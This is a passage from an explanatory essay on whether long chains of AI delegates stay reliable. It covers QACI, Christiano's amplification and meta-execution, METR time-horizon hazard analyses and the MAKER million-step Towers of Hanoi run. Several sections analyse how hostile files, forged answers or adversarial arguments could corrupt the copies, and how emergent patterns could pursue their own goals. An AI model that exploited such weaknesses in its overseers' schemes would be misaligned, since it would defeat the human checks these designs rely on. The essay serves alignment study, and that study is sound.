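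Leake didn't work out how well this would handle each kind of failure, so one can only infer it from the rules of the scheme. It should handle the truck almost perfectly. If one Cindy in 10,000 fails to answer, independently of the others, then with three Cindys per layer, the chance that at least one of a million layers gets no answer is one in a million. A thousand per layer is therefore far more than this problem needs.

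The variations are essential because Leake described the process as deterministic. If the thousand questions were identical, all thousand Cindys would take the same walk and step in front of the same truck. The commenter had suggested a simpler fix, code that adds "attempt 2" at the top of the file and tries again. This should also work, because the extra words make the day slightly different, and a difference of a few seconds is enough to avoid a truck. Such a difference won't help if a fuse blows whenever Cindy runs a certain large calculation and all thousand of them decide to run it.

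The mathematical version of the proposal includes some spare answers. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, give each question a distribution of possible answers, taken from many possible futures of the altered day. If the likeliest answer is unusable, an expression can move on to the next. But the formula identifies answers by a signature, and Leake acknowledged that an AI launched later could fill the future with forged ones. Her remedy was to accept the matching text closest in time to the question. If Cindy never answers, the closest match could presumably be a hostile forgery, which the formula would accept in place of the missing answer.

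The mathematical version also largely solves the coffee problem. Leake and Persson assume a rule for reading text as mathematics, under which "1+2" gives 3 and "hello" gives nothing. The first simulated Cindy's reply must also lead to a function that scores the AI's possible actions, which they use in place of a utility function. Text produced by a coffee cup is very unlikely to meet this requirement.

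A small slip in a long, valid expression is more dangerous. An expression missing one minus sign might still be valid but give the worst actions the highest scores. A filter that looks for garbled text wouldn't catch this, and neither would the signature. The signature is a code calculated from the question and the answer, so if the answer already contains the slip when the code is calculated, the two will still match.

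The other 999 Cindys probably didn't make the same slip, so comparing their answers could expose it. As with Christiano's agents, no two answers will be worded alike, so counting identical ones won't work. But the Cindys could vote on some simple questions. If a line could end only when 900 of them agreed that the work was finished, no single accident could end it.

### What the copies have in common

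If the Cindys erred independently, a dozen per layer would be plenty for a million layers, even if each were wrong 1% of the time. The value of having a thousand per layer therefore depends on which sources of error they share.

Every layer uses the same filter. If it can't detect a certain kind of wrong answer, and that kind turns up once in 100,000 layers, the filter will let it through about ten times over a million layers. It could also delete good answers, for instance by treating a useful new notation as garbled every time a Cindy invents it. And it would have to delete or condense a great deal, because a thousand full answers take up 1,000 gigabytes and the next question has room for only one gigabyte. Unless each Cindy writes no more than a megabyte, the filter has to select the ideas worth keeping, which is much harder than detecting nonsense.

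The first layer has no redundancy, because a single Cindy must write the expression that calls the other thousand. If she fails one time in 10,000, the whole scheme fails at least that often. This risk doesn't grow with the length of the line, but an undetected mistake in her expression would affect every layer after it. She could reduce the risk by writing and testing the filter with colleagues before the real interval begins, so the first simulated Cindy only has to copy it.

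The copies also share Cindy's beliefs and weaknesses, which changing the wording won't remove. Leake accepted that many people would handle such a process badly, but argued that it needs only one person or group who could be trusted to do it well. Her first version suggested sending questions to many different people who could work together, and they would presumably share fewer mistakes than a thousand copies of Cindy. But more people and more time also mean more accidents. The commenter with the truck thought the whole alignment community working for six months would be more likely to succeed than one person with a few hours, but that it would make other problems worse.

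Leake did keep one kind of error from accumulating. To ask Cindy anything, the formula has to locate her random file within a mathematical description of the universe, and it might pick the wrong place. Leake worried that such errors would build up if every call repeated the search, so the first call passes the location to all later ones. A mistake in that first search makes every layer wrong, but the search happens once instead of a million times. Each call still has to locate a new answer.

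A similar problem arises because the AI can't be certain which of many possible universes it is in. Leake and Persson's simplest option is to average the scores that Cindy's answers give in all of them. A commenter imagined that the AI assigns 5% probability to universes in which the answers are hostile. Averaging would give hostile answers some influence on every decision. If the AI instead picked one universe at random and followed Cindy's answer there, it would avoid hostile influence 95% of the time, though the commenter wasn't sure this was safer. Extra Cindys can't help, because all the copies in a hostile universe are compromised together.

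### Ideas that spread from copy to copy

Leake conceded that strange ideas could take over the network of Cindys. Her only answer was that this seemed unlikely enough for the plan still to have promise.

A simple model shows roughly what "unlikely" requires. Suppose ten Cindys in the next layer read each answer, and if it contains a false idea, each of them has probability a of adopting and repeating it. While few Cindys hold the idea, the number of answers containing it is multiplied by 10a on average in each layer. If a is 5%, the idea soon dies out, after appearing in two answers on average. If a is 20%, it has an 84% chance of taking hold, and within about ten layers more than half of the thousand Cindys will probably believe it. A majority vote then preserves the idea, and nothing in the answers would lead the filter to reject them, since they are well written and agree with each other.

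True ideas also start with one Cindy and spread because others find them convincing, so a vote strict enough to block every new idea would block progress too. The scheme therefore relies on Cindy being much easier to convince of true things than of false ones. It helps that every Cindy starts the day with the same uncorrupted mind, and that an idea has to convince her within a single interval through text alone. But an argument that convinces one fresh Cindy will probably convince most of the others, and a billion Cindys have many chances to come up with such an argument.

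Leake was less confident about the hostile machine. She said she would have to hope that nobody built one during any simulated interval. She wondered whether a thousand Cindys checking each other might help, but thought it probably wouldn't, because the machine could hack the Cindys. The dialogue lists this among the problems that still need work.

The simulated intervals are separate, so a hostile machine can reach the other Cindys only through the file it sends. The file might contain a persuasive text, or software that a later Cindy runs without knowing what it does. If one such file can corrupt everyone who reads it, adding more Cindys to each layer raises the risk. Suppose one interval in a billion produces a hostile file. A million-layer line with one Cindy per layer has a 0.1% chance of containing one. With a thousand Cindys per layer, there are a billion intervals and the chance rises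 to 63%. The intervals also might not be independent, because if some laboratory was close to launching a dangerous AI that week, it was close in all of them.

### Attacks and how to make them harder

Christiano faced the same problem with HCH. He defined an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument that persuades one of his copies to sabotage the group. Reliability amplification doesn't help, because ten copies who read the same argument will all sabotage the group. He used the term "security amplification" for combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

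He measured security by how hard it is to find a harmful input, and wanted each round of amplification to multiply that difficulty. He thought this would probably work only if the agents were already fairly secure, meaning that random questions rarely caused failures.

His proposed method, meta-execution, keeps any single member from seeing the whole input. He imagined an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In ordinary delegation, a letter containing that phrase would disable whoever opened it. In meta-execution, the member in charge learns only that a sentence has arrived and that it consists of a list of words. Each word goes to a separate copy of the agent, which can answer questions about it. By questioning the copies, the member in charge can work out that the sentence denies that somebody is doing something, and gradually build up its meaning without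 reading the phrase. Members also behave somewhat randomly, so that an attacker can't count on one of them to put the phrase back together. If a message is long, one round of amplification can split it into sentences, and another can split the sentences into words.

Splitting is less obviously useful against a misleading argument, since somebody eventually has to judge it. Christiano suggested that members read a summary of the steps that led others to accept the argument and ask whether those steps should have been convincing. They can send any doubtful step to more copies for closer inspection. A wrong argument might still pass this review at every level, though Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure what to make of an argument that kept passing.

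Sometimes a judgement rests on an intuition that the person can't break down further. For example, someone might panic at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and give an irrational answer. Christiano suggested asking about many versions with different details and treating each reaction as only one piece of evidence. Leake's slight variations could serve the same purpose, but only if they change the detail that triggers the failure.

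### Whether small questions are safe

Christiano also sketched an argument for why splitting questions might make a group more secure. Let μ(Q) be the probability that he would come up with question Q if someone asked him to pick a question at random. The complexity of Q is −log μ(Q), so questions he would rarely think of count as complex. He imagined that half the time he would first pick a random question and then choose one of the N sub-questions that arise in answering it. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to a sub-question Q′, then

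μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …)/2N.

So Q′ is simpler than its source question if the source question makes up less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With 16 sub-questions the limit is 1/32, so each sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about its source. Asking for the date of an event easily meets this condition, because the date could matter to whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, and many other questions.

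Suppose the members can keep splitting questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on a person. The group could then handle a dangerous input without any member seeing anything dangerous. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

Christiano thought people could test whether simple questions are safe. Ten people working full time, each producing a question every 30 seconds, would produce about two million a year. He guessed that searching deliberately would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. The team could then feasibly check whether 100 million random questions include an attack, and he would have been surprised if a careful person failed the test. He felt fairly safe relying on 100 million questions and fairly unsafe with 10^30.

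A million layers of a thousand Cindys would ask a billion questions. If 100 million random questions contained no attacks, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 100 million are attacks. At that rate, a billion questions could still include about 30 attacks. Questions deep in such a process also aren't random, because they come from whatever ideas have survived so far.

Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one, and he hoped someone would find a better one. He expected the group to lose some abilities when questions were split. A person may be able to translate a French sentence without being able to explain how, so a group whose members never see the whole sentence will translate it worse. After enough splitting, the group might be able to offer no better help than suggesting a dictionary. He left open whether a large enough group could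 become arbitrarily capable if its members could answer only the billion most common questions.

He also noticed a danger much like Leake's strange ideas. A group selects for whatever patterns spread best among its members, and these patterns might become powerful agents with their own goals, even if every individual behaves well. He thought security and reliability amplification could probably solve this if they worked on groups as well as individuals, but said the tools to analyse it were missing. In a later note, he wrote that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

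The argument also suits a tree much better than a line, because questions in a tree are supposed to get simpler on the way down. In a line, Cindy's notes will probably get longer and more intricate with each layer, so nothing keeps them below the complexity at which attacks begin. QACI would let her build a tree in which each Cindy reads only a small piece, and Leake left any such design to the user. But a Cindy would have to set it up in the early layers, before the first dangerous message arrived, when the fewest others could catch her mistakes.

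## Whether language models fail at a constant rate per step

The simple chain formula assumes every step fails with the same probability. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied this formula to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. If every token has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is right about once in 23,000 tries. LeCun concluded that such models were doomed to fail on long outputs.

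Yet models do write many pages that hold together, and they often correct themselves along the way. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, explain this by arguing that only a few key tokens decide whether a text is correct. A key token might state a fact or a logical connection. Most other tokens just finish a phrase or follow from what is already on the page. If k of the n tokens are key tokens with error rate e₁, and the rest have a much lower error rate e₂, the text is correct with probability of about

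(1 − e₁)^k × (1 − e₂)^(n − k).

If e₂ is practically zero, the length of a text, n, affects the chance of success only through k, the number of key decisions. If k stays fixed, making the text longer adds almost no risk. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls only as a power of n.

But the main measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite is a proportion: about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If that share stays the same in longer texts, the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially with length, only 11 times more slowly. With a 1% error rate per key token, a text would be correct 91% of the time at 100 tokens, 40% at 1,000 and 0.01% at 10,000. They hypothesize that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the text, n, but acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark. Their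 argument is a good reply to LeCun's assumption of a uniform error rate. It is less reassuring about a chain of delegates in which every layer does necessary work, because each layer adds at least one key decision.

### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can carry out a long task when they already have the plan and all the knowledge they need. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added that to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

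All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the error rate wasn't constant, although a constant rate of 4.5% per turn would have produced the same failure rate by turn 15. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones that did just as well on the first. Taking a majority vote over several outputs helped only slightly.

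Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets long, or because earlier mistakes in it lead the model to make more of the same kind. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measuring accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. This harm shrank as models got larger, and models with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) were nearly perfect at turn 100. But every model, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It probably happens because models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so wrong sums in the history make further wrong sums more likely.

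In this experiment a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total is already wrong. Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so it doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run. It does harm in tasks where a chain could recover from its first mistake, because it makes the next steps less reliable.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the models Sinha and colleagues tested. Versions of Qwen3 trained to think first were as accurate on turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. They may have learned in training to give the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Their context also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, and they didn't refer back to their old answers. Removing the earlier turns helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their answers helped only partly.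 This is encouraging for delegation, where each layer can start with a fresh copy that reads only the current total. The copy would still inherit any error in that total, but its context wouldn't contain the long record of earlier mistakes.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words whose values a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it would make about one error in 10,000 steps. This is only a rough guide to its reliability in a chain where each step depends on the last, because a model can add numbers in any order or in separate groups.

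### Learning the wrong lesson from a failure

When an AI agent's call to a software tool fails, the program running the agent usually adds the call and the error message to the conversation and lets the agent try again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this practice on six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The average probability that the models would choose the faulty call from four options was 6% before the failure was added to the conversation and 54% afterward.

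To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that didn't indicate success or failure. 83% of the effect remained, and it came from the presence of the failed call in the text. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition of any method tested, because a model that always picks its most likely answer will repeat that answer when given the same context. A retry therefore needs a changed context that doesn't include the failed call word for word.

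These models are tiny by current standards, but larger agents can have similar trouble. Gumaan cites Yang's model of retries, fitted to results on a set of real software problems, in which the error rate is 7.1 times as high after a failed attempt as before it. Long histories can also impair agents that have access to everything they need. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks but less than 10% when the same tasks came at the end of a long interaction. They mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

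### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Most real tasks have no obvious number of steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that an attempt that hasn't failed yet is equally likely to fail in each successive minute of the task, measured in human working time. Under a constant hazard, the chance of success declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon,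 and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long.

METR's data fitted a constant failure rate reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

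People didn't fit the pattern. They completed about half of tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks that took 12 hours, whereas a constant hazard predicts 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for six hours.) People may be better at recovering from errors. But the human curve combined people of different ability, and Ord noted that such a mixture declines more slowly than any one person's curve would.

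In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

e^(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s is the scale parameter and κ is the shape parameter. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for humans, so the hazard seemed to fall as agents got further into a task.

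### Why easy tasks can look like recovery

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Overall, the agent completes 74% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. Success drops steeply at first and then hardly at all, because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by the one-hour mark and only the easy ones are left. From the overall curve alone, the agent would seem to have learned to avoid mistakes.

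Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. Any curve of the form above with κ at or below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or even from tasks whose hazards rise. The same is true of the S-shaped curve that METR uses, if it isn't too steep. Measuring either curve more precisely wouldn't show which kind of task produced it.

Running the same task twice can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, which is 44% of the time in the example. If the hazard rises during a task, the two one-hour attempts both succeed more often than the two-hour attempt does, and if it falls, less often. In general, if k is the shape within each task, two attempts at length t both succeed as often as one attempt at length 2^(1/k) × t.

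Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no sign of falling hazards in any model. In the older of two data sets, the results indicated rising hazards for all five of the most capable models, including o3 and GPT-5. In the newer data set, the main analysis indicated rising hazards for nine of the ten most capable models, but when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timing people, the results indicated rising hazards for none of them.

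The test assumes that separate runs of a task don't fail for a shared reason, and that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. It also treats a short task as the beginning of a longer one, but METR's tasks are all different, so an apparent rise in the hazard may only mean that the tasks' difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need to do them. The evidence is enough to overturn the conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but too weak to show that they become more likely to.

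Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks, whereas difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Treating each human minute as an equally risky step is a poor approximation even on average.

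### From a 50% horizon to a million layers

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A deep chain needs steps that almost never fail, and a 50% horizon reveals little about those. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The longest tasks it can do at higher success rates depend heavily on the shape of the curve:

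| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Curve with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.8 seconds |

METR's S-shaped curve fits about as well as the curve with a flexible κ, but Ord noted that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20.

If each layer of a chain does ten minutes of human work, as each player did in the relay experiment, a constant hazard implies that this model would fail at one layer in about 230, or about 4,300 times in a million layers. With κ at 0.6, it would fail at one layer in 31. For a million layers to have a 99% chance of success, the 50% horizon would have to double about 19 more times with a constant hazard, or 36 times with κ at 0.6. At the current pace, that would take less than six years in the first case and almost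 eleven in the second. Nobody has data on failures rare enough to tell which curve is closer to the truth.

The horizons are also uncertain because they depend on estimates of how long people need for each task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis.

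A horizon also averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for a model. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A 50% success rate therefore often means that a model can do some tasks reliably and can't do others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar differences in the company's own work. In October, its agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

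OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If agents failed at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so they would have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, and the prediction would have been 5%. Agents may recover from some of their mistakes, but a mix of easy and hard tasks would also make success on the longer tasks higher than predicted. Either way, someone planning a deep chain would have to measure the failure rate on that chain's own steps.

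Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly and planting errors in some of the runs. This could separate the effects of recovery and self-conditioning from differences between tasks. Extending the results to a million steps would still be difficult. GPT-5 could handle at most 2,176 steps in the adding experiment, and in a task of that length, a failure that occurs once in a million steps would appear in only about one run in 460.

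## The million-step experiment and the task on which its method failed

In November 2025, a system called MAKER solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Its language model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so without error correction it would have had practically no chance of finishing. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) explains how voting and filtering kept those errors out of the solution. A few months later, other researchers tried the same kind of voting on a puzzle of only 195 moves, and with one model it failed every time.

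### Towers of Hanoi

The million-move puzzle was Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had asked single models to write out all the moves in one answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but almost never succeeded with eight or more, and giving it the solution method didn't help. It made its first error around move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve, although the early moves are no harder in the larger puzzle.

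The models may have understood the puzzle despite this failure. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models could write a short program that solves it for 15 disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit rule for each move and relabelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution was useless. The models' results fitted a build-up of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning.

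Newer models do better. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Towers of Hanoi puzzles on its own and 91% with a planning system. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy dropped sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size.

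### One call per move

In MAKER, each call to the model produces a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt.

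MAKER delegates in a line, with short, complete notes. Players in the relay experiment could spend their whole ten minutes reading what others had left them, but a MAKER agent needs only one position and one move. It also never sees a record of earlier mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that seeing such a record makes further mistakes more likely.

A single model solving the whole puzzle only has to list the moves, so having to write out the new position as well adds a chance of error. Even so, when Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the error rate per move stayed about the same. They could measure this rate with little compute because the strategy determines the right answer at every step, which let them test any step without playing through the earlier ones.

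### Voting until one answer leads by k

MAKER keeps calling the model on the same step until one answer has k more votes than any other, so the number of votes isn't fixed in advance. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If every right vote in it became wrong and every wrong vote right, the wrong answer would finish k ahead instead. The reversed sequence has k more wrong votes than right ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, so the vote picks the right answer with probability

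1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A chain of s steps needs every vote to come out right, which happens with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With p at 0.999, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Required lead, k | Average votes per step | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.004 | 35% |
| 3 | 3.006 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 4.008 | 99.9999% |

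An ordinary vote among five copies would fail on about 1% of such chains. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts that to 0.1%. This takes only about three votes per step, because the first three copies nearly always agree and the system collects more votes only when they don't.

Raising k by one makes a wrong decision p/(1 − p) times less likely, which is 999 times in this example. A chain 999 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger to be equally reliable. The required k grows with the logarithm of s, and the total number of calls grows as s log s. Votes on the same step can run in parallel, so with enough computers the running time grows only in proportion to s.

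Less accurate models need many more votes. For a 90% chance of solving the puzzle, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of eight, which takes about ten votes per step. One that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 40, which takes about 200 votes per step. As with an ordinary majority vote, extra votes make the result worse if the model is right less than half the time and the wrong copies agree.

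### Why longer calls cost more

One might expect to save money by having each call make several moves. But a sequence of m moves is entirely right only with probability p^m, and copies that go wrong in different places don't produce matching answers. Meyerson and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that the right sequence competes against a single wrong one. Most samples of a long sequence match neither and are wasted, which multiplies the cost by

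1/p^(m − 1).

With p at 0.999, putting ten moves in each call adds less than 1% to the cost, but 1,000 moves multiply it by 2.7 and 10,000 moves by about 22,000. Putting all the moves for 20 disks in one call would multiply the cost by a number with 456 digits. The formula understates the cost of long calls because it assumes a constant error rate per move and counts only one of the possible wrong sequences.

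The formula leaves out the fixed cost of rereading the prompt on each call, so it doesn't show that one move per call is always cheapest. It does explain why voting must be frequent. Lyons and Vanderkulk's calculations for triplicated computers led to the same conclusion in 1962.

### Rejecting malformed answers

MAKER's other protection is a filter that discards suspicious answers before they count as votes. It rejects any answer longer than 750 tokens. It also rejects any answer in the wrong format, and then the model tries again. The correct format gives the move as exactly three whole numbers and the new position as three lists that together contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

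The task is so small that a long answer suggests an error. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one example, a model treated a disk as movable while another lay on top of it, and so wrongly concluded that three moves were legal. Its instructions said that only one was, so it went over the same positions repeatedly until it reached the 2,048-token limit in the middle of its final answer.

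In early tests, Meyerson and colleagues used a program that repaired common formatting mistakes and recovered the intended answer. For the main run, they discarded misformatted answers instead, because they thought a model that gets the format wrong has often got the reasoning wrong too.

Leake hoped that a filter would remove garbled answers from the line of Cindys. MAKER's filter also catches some failures that would otherwise be silent. A position with a missing disk looks normal to the next agent, but the filter counts the disks, so the system can detect the error and request another answer.

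But the filter doesn't check whether a move is legal. A position with disk 13 on top of disk 2 passes, as long as no disk is missing or listed twice.

### The run and its hardest step

Meyerson and colleagues compared models by the estimated cost of a run with a 95% chance of success. Small models without special training in reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced ones and cost much less. The team chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, for which the formula gave a lead of three. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable.

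The million-step experiment also tested whether errors were independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice. This is limited evidence of independence because, at an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a 20% chance of recurring, there would be an 11% chance of seeing no overlap.

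In the full run, the first vote on each step was the model's most likely answer, and later votes were sampled with a little randomness. All 1,048,575 moves were right. The first three votes settled the vast majority of steps, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round. The simpler rule of accepting the first answer to get three votes would also have solved the puzzle.

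One success in one attempt doesn't establish a success rate of 95%, or even 50%. The individual votes are more informative, and they show that errors weren't fully independent. If every step had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Stricter filtering reduced it. Overlong answers are rare, so removing them barely changes the average error rate. The filter therefore helped mainly by making errors less likely to occur together.

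Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The smallest disk had just moved, and the only legal move that didn't involve it was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but many copies took the first number on disk 2's peg, 14, for the top disk. They therefore chose to move disk 13 onto that peg, which would have placed it on disk 2.

For the right answer to lead by exactly three after 18 votes, at least eight must have been wrong. At a uniform error rate of one in 1,000, this would practically never happen. The wrong copies all chose the same move, but some wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the list and others at the end. Because MAKER compares whole positions, it counted these as two different answers.

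That split helped the right answer. If copies had been right 55% of the time and all the wrong ones had agreed, the wrong answer would have reached a lead of three first about 35% of the time, ruining the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples afterwards and found that the right answer's lead kept growing, but they acknowledged that a single step with an unusually high error rate could ruin a long task. They suggested rewording the prompt between votes, much as Leake wanted to ask each Cindy a slightly different question.

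### A small test of recursive splitting

In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had agents divide up problems, which the agents in the main run never did. They used gpt-4.1-mini in every role. An agent receives a multiplication problem and proposes two simpler problems and a way to combine their answers. Other agents receive the simpler problems and can split them again, up to a depth of five. Agents at the bottom solve their problems directly, and the answers pass back up the tree.

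This is very close to Ought's example of multiplying 351 by 5019 with the help of assistants, except that voting protects every stage. For each split, solution and combination, the system generates 2k − 1 candidates, and other agents vote until one candidate has k votes. The voters choose among the candidates, as in Christiano's groups of three, so the candidates don't have to be identical.

Accuracy rose with k. At the highest k, the system solved all the multiplications of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those of two six-digit numbers, better than a single agent did. The test shows that agents can sometimes choose how to split a task and still benefit from voting. But multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways to split it, and five levels are far too few to show how rare failures add up in a deep tree.

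### What made the million steps manageable

The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to plan. Cognizant's own summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan and leaves planning and coming up with ideas for future work. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated planning from execution, because otherwise a failed run would not show whether the model had chosen a bad plan or carried out a good one badly.

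Every step also had exactly one right answer, which made it easy to count votes and to measure the error rate beforehand. For open-ended steps, where good answers rarely match word for word, Meyerson and colleagues proposed having a model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the model's mistakes would add to the chain's errors.

Information can get lost when one agent hands work to another, a loss that *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) calls the handoff tax. MAKER avoids almost all of it by passing on the complete position of the disks, which contains everything the next agent needs. That position fits into three short lists, but few real tasks can be described so briefly.

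Finally, an ordinary program of a few lines can solve the puzzle without errors. Meyerson and colleagues replied that they wanted to study how reliability scales with length, which required a task whose every step they could check. This is a fair defence, but it leaves open how many useful tasks are both easy to break into such steps and too hard for ordinary software.

They also argued that splitting work into such small steps could make AI safer. An agent that sees only one step is easier to confine and inspect, agents working separately have less opportunity to collude, and small models may be less dangerous. These advantages apply to harm that an individual agent might cause, but they don't address Yudkowsky's objection that harmless workers can faithfully carry out a harmful program. MAKER's agents would have followed a bad strategy as reliably as a good one.

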